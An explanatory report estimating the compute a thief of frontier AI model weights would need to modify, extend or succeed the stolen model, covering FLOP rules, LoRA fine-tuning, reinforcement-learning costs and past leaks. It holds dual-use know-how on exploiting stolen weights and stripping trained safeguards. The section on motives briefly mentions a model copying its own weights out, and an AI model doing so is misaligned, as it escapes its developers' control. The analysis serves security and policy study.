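# The compute needed to extend stolen AI model weights into next-generation models

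## What stolen weights contain and what they leave out

A large language model is a program that generates text, and almost everything it can do depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights, along with code that matches the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the operations between them), can run the model. A thief who copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, gets the result of its training without paying for it. But to change or improve that model, or to build its successor, the thief has to do more training, which takes specialised chips, often thousands of them.

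Chip export controls require a company to get a licence, which the government may refuse, before it sells advanced AI chips or the machines that make them to buyers in certain countries. The United States uses these controls chiefly to limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers. A thief restricted by them might have skilled engineers and a perfect copy of the model, but far fewer advanced chips than the developer it stole from. How far that thief could extend the model depends on how much compute each kind of training needs and on what the stolen file lacks.

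### How training fills the weights

The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The checkpoint at the end of pre-training is the base model. It has a broad command of language and facts, but it tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it.

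Everything after that is called post-training. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a math problem. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, often a program that runs tests or checks the final answer, scores the rollout, and the training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

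All of these stages change the same set of weights. RL adjusts the weights that pre-training produced rather than adding a separate module. A copy of the finished model therefore includes the effects of both, and the thief has not had to spend the compute for either. The copy does not include the tasks and graders used in RL. A model that learned to write good code through a very large number of scored attempts has that skill in its weights, but the test suites that produced the scores are stored on the developer's servers.

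### Two cost rules

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations. When a model processes one token, each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the model costs 2 FLOP per weight. Training also requires a pass backwards through the network, to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and that costs about 4 more. Hence two rules of thumb:

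- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
- Text-generation FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of weights determines how much memory such a model needs, while the much smaller active number determines how much arithmetic it does per token. Both rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to all earlier ones, which becomes noticeable in very long documents and rollouts.

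By the first rule, pre-training an invented model with a trillion weights, 100 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To convert FLOP into chip-hours, Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) divide by the chip's peak speed, by utilisation (the fraction of that peak the work achieves) and by 3,600 seconds. They use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is the same for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. For pre-training, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent.

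At 28 percent utilisation, an H100 delivers almost exactly 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the invented model requires 12 million H100-hours, or 50 days on 10,000 chips. Across the full range of utilisation, the requirement is between just under 10 million and about 22 million H100-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, 12 million hours cost $18 million to $36 million.

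Generating text appears to take far less compute by comparison. Generating a billion tokens with the same model takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 200 H100-hours at that exchange rate. However, the rate understates the chip-hours needed, because chips that produce text one token at a time are idle for much of the time while data moves from memory. For RL, which consists largely of generation, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Choosing one range over the other can change an estimate of RL chip-hours severalfold.

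### Which copy the thief holds

"The weights" of a model can mean several different files. A finished model is the most immediately useful, since it works as the developer's customers know it and its RL is already done. A base model has had no post-training, so a thief who has only that must do all the RL and get the tasks and graders elsewhere. However, post-training tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, and further RL needs variety to find better ones, so a thief would ideally want the base model as well as the finished one.

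The stolen file may also be a compressed copy made for deployment. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits than they used in training, which makes the model cheaper to serve. At 16 bits per weight, the invented model takes up 2 terabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At 4 bits, it fits on seven. The compressed copy is more useful to a thief who has few chips and only wants to run the model.

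Compressed weights are less suited to further training. A single training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding would wipe out most of the changes. The thief can expand the weights into a finer format and train from there, but this does not restore the digits that compression discarded. The resulting loss in quality is often small, and more training can repair some of it. A bigger problem arises if the developer serves a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one, because stealing it does not give the thief the larger model.

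### What the file lacks

Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stealing the weights reveals a model's architecture "but not much else". Even the architecture may take some work to recover. The sizes of the arrays show how many layers there are and how wide they are, but the arrays don't record some of the operations between layers. One commenter in the forum thread *how useful could stolen ai model weights be without knowing* guesses that a thief with only a list of named arrays would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to get a working model, depending on how many novelties the design contains. The top of that range is hard to take literally. The same commenter calls the scenario unrealistic, because a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach important parts of the code too.

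Code that runs a model is much simpler than code that trains one. Training code has to split the work across thousands of chips, recover when some of them fail and, for RL, synchronise generation with weight updates. Skilled engineers can write their own training code or adapt open-source versions, but this takes months and results in lower chip utilisation, so they get less training from each chip-hour.

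Missing the optimizer state sets a thief back less than its size suggests. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. The common kind keeps two running averages for every weight, usually with a high-precision copy of the weight. For the invented model, this could come to 12 terabytes, six times the size of the 16-bit weights, and a deployed model needs none of it. A thief can resume training without it by starting the averages at zero and keeping the first steps small while the averages build up again.

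A thief can make small changes to a stolen model with few training examples, but training a new model takes trillions of tokens. Raw web text is easy to get, but the thief can't copy the developer's filtering methods, licensed material or data mixture proportions out of the weights. RL tasks and graders are probably harder to replace than this data. Each task needs an environment in which the model can act and a grader that is hard to cheat. The stolen model learns nothing from tasks it already solves every time, so the thief needs new tasks slightly harder than those the developer's RL trained it to solve.

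Stolen weights reveal the final design, but not which alternatives the developer tried or why they failed. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and unreleased models. Banerjee allows that a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them if the developer had trained it on its own internal documents. A commenter under the post doubts that current frontier models have such material in their training data.

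### Whether it has happened

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights. The best-known leak dates from early 2023. The security company Snyk recounts that someone with authorised access to Meta's LLaMA, a model meant for researchers, posted its weights on a public forum.

The closest recent case is two break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for its customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the attack to a financially motivated criminal group. The intruders accessed some customers' model weights, which 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes as incomplete and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, as unfinished. The difference matters to a thief because part of a file will not run, while a checkpoint from the middle of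 training is a working model that has had less training. Neither 林 nor 杨 names the models or indicates that they belonged to a frontier developer.

Other incidents involved access to a model or to a company's systems, with no known loss of weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors used a flaw to reach Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, but nobody took weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation from American models. Distillation copies a model's behaviour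 from its answers and requires no access to the weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not notice. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews cited by the Financial Times in December 2026 placed both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 keeps out criminals but does not reliably stop hackers who work for a state. Anthropic disputes the reviews, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Yet Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 lists state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.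 The companies may not close this gap soon. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that stronger measures, such as isolating systems from outside networks, could slow the companies' own work.

### Three ambitions

Banerjee's post, written in about an hour, lists seven reasons to steal weights, including two mainly to explain why they would gain the thief little. A thief who sold access to the model could not match the developer's prices without its chips and scale, and a thief looking for research secrets would find few in the weights. The other five are misuse with the safeguards removed, sale to another state, early use of an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research, public release on ideological grounds, and theft by the model itself, which copies its own weights out. The list does not include training the stolen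 weights into a stronger model, and in nearly all of these cases the thief simply runs the model, perhaps after a little retraining.

A thief who does train might have one of three goals. Modifying the model means changing how it behaves, such as its style or its habits on a narrow set of tasks, without much changing its general ability. Extending the model means adding capability by training the same weights further, through RL or continued pre-training (more next-token training on new text). Building a successor means using the stolen model to help make a new one, with new or enlarged weights.

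The table uses the first compute rule to show how far apart these are for the invented model, assuming a thief has 1,000 H100s that each perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

| Ambition | Example | H100-hours | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 60 | About 4 minutes |
| Extend | Continued pre-training on 1 trillion tokens | 600,000 | 25 days |
| Build a successor | Twice the active parameters, twice the tokens | 48 million | About 5½ years |

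These figures cover only the final training runs, not experiments or failed runs, and they assume the successor is trained from scratch. A thief would look for ways to use the stolen model to shorten the final run.

A "next-generation" model can be defined as one that matches the capability of the model the victim releases after the stolen one. By this definition, a larger model that performs no better does not qualify, but a heavily retrained old model might.

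Suppose a thief uses all its chips for RL on programming tasks and matches the victim's next release in coding, but that release has also improved at mathematics, scientific work and reading long documents. Under the current definition, the thief has failed to build a next-generation model, though this may hardly matter if it wants to write software or automate AI research. Its model is more accurately described as "next-generation in coding", which takes much less compute to achieve than a match across the board. The thief also has to catch up before the victim releases another model, or the one it has matched will already be out of date.

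## Fine-tuning a stolen model

Fine-tuning takes less compute than any other way of changing a stolen model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each example answer token by token. It uses the same arithmetic per token as pre-training, but on far fewer tokens. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, pre-trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Born To Be Agentic*. A fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens is 155,000 times smaller.

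Fine-tuning the hypothetical trillion-weight model on such a dataset takes 60 H100-hours, which cost $90 to $180 at Denain and Wu's rental prices. Fitting the training run into the chips' memory is harder than paying for the compute.

### Why memory runs out first

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The chips usually hold a 16-bit working copy of each weight (2 bytes) and its gradient, which records how the weight should change to reduce the error (another 2 bytes). *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts another 12 bytes per weight for the optimizer state. Although each token uses only a tenth of the invented model's weights, the training program must keep all 16 bytes for every weight.

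That comes to 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s, not counting the intermediate results from each batch. Those 200 chips would finish the arithmetic in 18 minutes. A single server with eight H100s could do the same arithmetic in seven and a half hours, but its chips can hold only 4 percent of the 16 terabytes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the weights. The training program pairs each frozen weight matrix W with two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, which engineers call an adapter. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, so together they contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but the rank limits how complicated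 a change it can make.

Frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state. According to *LoRAFusion* (2025), this cuts memory from 16 bytes per weight to 2, plus a small amount for the adapter. For a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that adapters cut the optimizer's running averages from about 800 gigabytes to 18.

LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory. Ordinary training uses each weight matrix in three multiplications that take the same amount of compute: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to the previous layer, and one computes how the matrix should change. LoRA skips the last one for the frozen matrix. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, September 2025) calculates that LoRA therefore needs slightly more than two-thirds of the FLOP of ordinary training.

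The table applies these figures to the invented model and 100 million tokens. It assumes an adapter with 1 percent as many numbers as the model, at 16 bytes each, and leaves out the intermediate results.

| Method | Memory | H100s needed to hold it | Arithmetic in H100-hours | Time on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 TB | 200 | 60 | 18 minutes |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 2.2 TB | 27 | 40 | 1½ hours |
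| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 0.7 TB | 9 | 40 | 4½ hours |

For comparison, a recipe in Nvidia's NeMo Automodel software fine-tunes Kimi K2.5, a real trillion-parameter model, on 256 H100s.

A thief with fewer chips can keep part of the data in ordinary server memory and move it to the chips as needed. Yang and colleagues trained every weight of a 122-billion-parameter model on four H100s this way. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers, used the same approach on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes keeping the optimizer's data off the chips and streaming it in pieces. Each full checkpoint was about 28 terabytes, which would take 75 to 90 minutes to save at the speed of the company's shared storage. KTransformers can fine-tune adapters for a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on even less hardware, two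 to four RTX 4090 gaming cards.

Good software can save as much time as extra chips. A developer at Workshop Labs, posting as addiefoote8, reports that the team's first working code trained Kimi K2 Thinking on 125 tokens a second, using a server with eight H200s (H100s with more memory). After a series of improvements, the speed on the same server rose to 6,660 tokens a second. Training on 100 million tokens would take about nine days at the first speed and four hours at the second.

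### What LoRA can match

Adapters need little memory, and they can match the results of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every setting. On instruction-following and reasoning examples, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended up just as good. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store.

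To match full fine-tuning, LoRA needs adapters on all the layers, especially the large blocks that hold most of the weights. Many earlier users had attached them only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one of nearly the same size on the large blocks. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used a very large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help. That matters less to a thief with few chips, since large batches mainly help keep many chips busy.

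For reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough, because one score at the end of a rollout supplies about one bit of information, however long the rollout is. The lab's run made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 math problems, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters in which to store them.

A similar calculation gives a rough limit for supervised data. The lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and notes that text typically carries about 1 bit per token. An adapter with 10 billion parameters for the invented model could then memorise some 20 billion tokens. A set of 100 million tokens fits easily, but a trillion tokens of continued pre-training would be fifty times the limit. The estimate is crude because a model can learn the general lessons of a text without memorising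 it.

Other experiments fit this pattern. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, fine-tuned on up to 30,000 examples of clinical note-taking, each about 6,000 tokens long. On the largest dataset, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while ranks 8 and above kept up. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises less favourable results that Biderman and colleagues obtained in 2024 with Llama 2. At ranks 16 and 64, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. According to the same paper, some earlier reports of parity used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to measure its score, which could make either method look better than it was.

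Developers have since used adapters on the largest open models. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes LoRA training and serving for models above a trillion parameters, with adapters that can be less than 1 percent of the base model's size. A thief would lose little by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on the small datasets that fine-tuning normally uses. LoRA falls short mainly when the aim is to teach the model a large body of new material.

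### Compressed and post-trained copies

LoRA also avoids part of the problem with compressed weights. The thief can leave the 4-bit weights as they are and train a 16-bit adapter beside them, so rounding does not erase the small changes. *Orbit*, an open-source framework for RL, trains trillion-parameter models this way on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The adapter has to stay separate because merging it into the 4-bit weights would mean rounding them again, which could undo some of the training.

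*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by the research group LMSYS, describes a system that used two versions of the model. One generated answers from the published 4-bit weights, while a 16-bit version computed the changes to the adapter. Training becomes unstable if the two versions' token probabilities differ too much, but the difference stayed small for the whole 12-hour run. Feng and Bertoncini suggest that Kimi K3 is unusually tolerant of the difference in precision because only 47 percent of its active parameters are in low precision. For GLM 5.2, another large Chinese model, the share is about 97 percent.

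How much accuracy a compressed copy of a model loses depends on when the developer compressed it. Rounding the weights after training introduces errors that the model never learned to handle. Moonshot rounded Kimi K2 Thinking's weights during post-training, so the model adapted to the errors, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) describes the result as lossless. A thief who copied such a file would have very nearly the model that the developer intended to serve.

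Reversing post-training is harder than working around compression. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with 21 billion parameters, without its base model. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, reasoned that most of the pre-trained knowledge must still be in the weights, so a small change might restore the base model's behaviour. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), he trained an adapter to predict ordinary web text, using about 20,000 documents and four days on eight H200s. The adapter has 60 million parameters, 0.3 percent of the model's total, according to Morris's model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, published under the username jxm.

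The resulting model continued ordinary text instead of reasoning step by step. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried, so some memorised text had survived post-training. But it sometimes went back to responding as an assistant when a prompt looked like a conversation. Morris said he had recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, "with some error", but he did not claim to have recovered its weights.

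Four days on eight chips is 768 chip-hours, or roughly $1,200 to $2,300 at the same rental prices. The arithmetic alone needed only about 4 H100-hours by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, since the model card implies at most 200 million tokens and gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters. Slow software probably explains much of the difference, because Morris's tools crashed often and supported few ways of training this kind of model. A thief who has only the finished model can cheaply get back something like a base model, but Morris's short tests do not establish whether its outputs are varied enough for further RL to work as well as it would from the original base model.

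### Two leaks

LLaMA leaked on 2 March 2023, a week after Meta announced it, according to iiab.live. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* carried a report calling it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Outsiders first got the model running on cheaper hardware. According to Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama*, they ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100, and the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook.

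LLaMA was a base model, and its greatest weakness, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, was its lack of instruction tuning. Eleven days after the leak, Stanford researchers supplied that tuning. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), they started with 175 human-written examples and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand them to 52,000, for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model then took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* notes that Alpaca performed comparably to the OpenAI model in tests but made up more facts. The Stanford team may not have needed the leak, since academic researchers could apply to Meta for access. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download,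 including versions already tuned for conversation.

In the second leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him describing Miqu as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made that old model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early tests in which Miqu still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most measures.

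Hobbyists expanded Miqu's weights to 16 bits and built their own models from them, including Midnight Miqu, which its maker tuned for storytelling. They do not appear to have published how much compute this took. In April 2024, less than three months after Mensch's statement, Meta released Llama 3 openly. Meta reported that human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version to Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as a service.

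In both cases, outsiders adapted the leaked model within weeks, but a developer with far more compute soon released a better model for free. Neither leaked model was the best at the time, so a stolen frontier model might keep its lead over open models for longer. The next release from the stolen model's developer would still overtake it unless the thief could make it more capable.

### What fine-tuning adds

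The best recent evidence of what fine-tuning adds to a very large model comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The team trained all 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips to improve it at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Some continued pre-training and 10,000 fine-tuning examples raised its average score on four benchmarks from 70.2 to 77.3 percent. On one of them, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 34 to 49 percent with fine-tuning alone, and to 59 percent when continued pre-training came first. So even within a speciality, continued pre-training could supply knowledge that the example answers left out. All four benchmarks test operations research, so the gains do not show that either model became more capable in general.

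Some apparent gains in capability may partly be changes in the format of a model's answers. After RL in the LMSYS run, Kimi K3 solved 23 of 30 competition math problems, up from 13. But the test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so the model may have improved partly by learning to write shorter answers.

Changing a stolen model's behaviour is even easier, and a thief can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. KTransformers reports that the model adapted within hours in tests of its method on dialogue style, the tone of translations and medical questions.

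General capability is harder to add because supervised fine-tuning teaches by imitation, which works best when the examples are better than what the model already writes. Alpaca's examples came from a stronger model, but a thief who holds one of the best models has few stronger ones to copy. Human experts can still write better answers in their own fields, but slowly. If an expert needs an hour for each 1,000-token answer, 100 million tokens take 100,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $10 million, while the compute to train on them costs less than $200. If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning can improve the model without better examples, but the model has to generate many attempts at each task, which takes far more compute.

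## The compute and chips a large reinforcement-learning run needs

A reinforcement-learning run repeats a short cycle, called a step, hundreds or thousands of times. Each step involves generating rollouts and updating weights. These tasks make different demands on chips, so a chip that does one badly may still do the other well.

### One step

At the start of a step, the training program draws tasks and sends them to the generators, the chips that run the model to produce rollouts. In the usual setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 math problems, which gives 768 rollouts. A grader scores each one. The trainers, a separate set of chips, then use the scores to update the weights. Of the 80 chips in that setup, 64 are generators and 16 are trainers.

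A raw score is a poor guide to what the model should learn, because almost every attempt at an easy task succeeds. The training program therefore compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its score minus the group's mean:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean score is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If 15 of the 16 had been correct, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of only about +0.06. If all 16 had been correct, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn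 nothing from the group.

GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, left out this step when it trained its model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. The division may matter little in general, since Khatri and colleagues got similar results with and without it.

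The step ends when the trainers send the new weights to the generators. In the simplest arrangement, the generators wait for those weights, and the trainers wait for the slowest rollout to finish. Large runs avoid much of this idle time by overlapping the two jobs. The generators keep running with weights that are a few steps old and often switch to newer ones mid-rollout. To correct for the lag, the trainers scale each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. They also limit the effect of extreme ratios so that no single token changes the weights too much.

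*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the company Prime Intellect in which each step took about 1,500 seconds with mid-rollout weight updates and more than twice as long without them.

### What a run costs

Let N be the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens in the rollouts used for training. By the two cost rules, the run needs at least 2NT FLOP to generate the rollouts and 6NT FLOP to train on them, or 8NT FLOP in total.

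Suppose the thief trains the invented model, with its 100 billion active parameters, on 5 trillion tokens of rollouts (for example, 100 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each). At 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the run takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the model's pre-training took. But RL uses chips less efficiently. At 10 percent utilisation, the run needs about 11 million H100-hours, nearly as many as the 12 million for pre-training at 28 percent. Renting the chips would cost $17 million to $34 million at the prices used earlier.

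The table shows how the chip time for the same 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP changes across the utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assume in their main text.

| Utilisation | H100-hours | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (low end for RL) | 22 million | 94 days |
| 10% | 11 million | 47 days |
| 20% (high end for RL) | 5.6 million | 23 days |
| 15% (low end for pre-training) | 7.5 million | 31 days |
| 35% (high end for pre-training) | 3.2 million | 13 days |

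A thief with 1,000 H100s at 10 percent utilisation would need 15 months for a run on 5 trillion tokens, and the victim would probably have released several new models by then. A run on 1 trillion tokens would take about three months on the same chips.

Prime Intellect's run suggests that 10 percent utilisation may be optimistic for a small team. It used 480 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, to train a model with 12 billion active parameters. Each step trained on 4,096 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens. Even if every rollout had reached that limit, a step would have needed 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the chips could have done 7.1 × 10²⁰ in the 1,500 seconds it took. Utilisation was therefore at most 3.6 percent, not counting discarded rollouts or the work of relating each token to earlier ones. This is below the range in Denain and Wu's main text but within the lower range in their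 appendix. At 3.6 percent, the example run would take 31 million H100-hours.

Most of the inefficiency is in generation. Prime Intellect used 44 servers to generate and 16 to train, although by the formula training takes three times as much arithmetic. Each generating chip therefore did only about an eighth as much of the counted arithmetic as each training chip. Khatri and colleagues used a 64-to-16 split, for which the same calculation gives a twelfth. The overall figure could plausibly reach 10 percent if the trainers ran at 30 percent and the generators at about 3 percent. The 10,000 chips in the example would then include about 2,500 trainers and 7,500 generators.

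The training chips may also be idle some of the time. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on a production run at Alibaba with more than 3,000 chips, five generating responses for every one training. In every step, the longest response was more than five times the average length. The training chips were idle for up to 62 percent of a step while they waited for enough rollouts.

### Rollouts the trainers never use

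The 8NT formula holds only if every generated token is used in training. In practice, the training program throws out rollouts from weights that are too old and groups of attempts that all got the same score. If the model generates k tokens for every one it trains on, the run requires (2k + 6)NT FLOP. The example run requires 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at k = 2 and 7 × 10²⁴ at k = 4.

The waste can be much greater than that. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Prime Intellect run that used about 4.5 times as much compute for generation as for training. If that ratio measures arithmetic performed and not just chip capacity, the model generated between 13 and 14 tokens for each one it trained on. At that rate the example run would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than pre-training. But Prime Intellect had little reason to limit generation, because volunteers supplied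 the chips for it. The team called the extra generation convenient because it let more volunteers take part.

Choosing tasks well reduces the waste. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a smaller model on an unfiltered set of math problems, its scores barely improved, but they improved significantly when the training set included only problems of middling difficulty for that model. To filter tasks this way, a thief must first run the stolen model several times on each one. A frontier model solves most public problems easily, so the thief might have to test many candidates to find enough useful ones.

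Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights would cut the minimum compute from 8NT to about 6NT. An adapter with 10 billion parameters could hold many times the information that 100 million rollouts supply at about one bit each, although Thinking Machines Lab tested only much smaller runs.

### Task environments

A math problem needs only a program that checks the answer, but a programming task needs an environment in which the model can edit files and run tests. This is typically an isolated virtual computer with a copy of a software project. Most environments run on ordinary server processors (Patel and AJ, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*), so they do not directly use a thief's AI chips.

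Environments that are slow to start can leave chips idle during reinforcement learning (RL). Gao and colleagues timed RL on software tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model, using 32 H800s. A normal step took 366 seconds, with 54 percent spent on generation, 23 percent on training and 15 percent on starting the environments. When some environments failed to start in time, the average step took 513 seconds. In production, this happened about once every ten steps until the team improved the system that delivered the environments' files.

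The environments for a large run take a lot of engineering. Prime Intellect kept more than 4,000 isolated environments running at once for its coding problems and prepared over 20,000 images of public software projects. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster and start more than 500 a second.

Building good tasks may matter more than refining the training method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's post-training gains to better synthetic data and environments, because the training method was standard. DeepSeek built the environments with automated pipelines. A thief could similarly use the stolen model to write tasks and graders, though this would take chip time away from the RL run.

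### Memory speed and arithmetic

Generators have low utilisation because a chip must read the model's active weights from memory for each new token. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP per token, so a chip generating a single rollout performs one FLOP per byte it reads. An H800 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, according to the specifications Gao and colleagues list. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would have to generate about 295 rollouts at once, using each weight it reads for all of them. A mixture-of-experts model needs several times as many, since each token passes through only a few of the expert blocks.

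Memory size limits how many rollouts the chips can extend at once. For each unfinished rollout, the chips store intermediate results for all the earlier tokens (the key-value cache) and read them again to generate each new token. The size of this cache depends heavily on the model's architecture. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that model's cache for a million tokens is about 2 percent of the size it would be in a common design. The hardware needed to generate long rollouts therefore depends partly on the stolen model's architecture, which the thief did not choose.

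Unlike generation, training is usually limited by arithmetic speed. The rollouts are already complete, so the trainers can process all the tokens of many rollouts together and use each weight thousands of times per read from memory. Pre-training works this way throughout. A chip with fast memory but slow arithmetic would therefore be a poor choice for pre-training but could work well for generating rollouts.

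### Spreading generation across sites

Generators do not need to communicate with one another. Any group of chips that holds a full copy of the model can receive tasks, generate rollouts and send them back as text. For the invented model, this group can be a single server with eight H100s if the weights are compressed to 4 bits.

Pre-training can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once, but Patel and AJ note that data generation for RL can expand and shrink with the available capacity. They know of at least one AI lab that generates training data on chips left idle when customer demand is low. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) notes that large RL jobs increasingly need to combine several clusters because one may not have enough usable chips.

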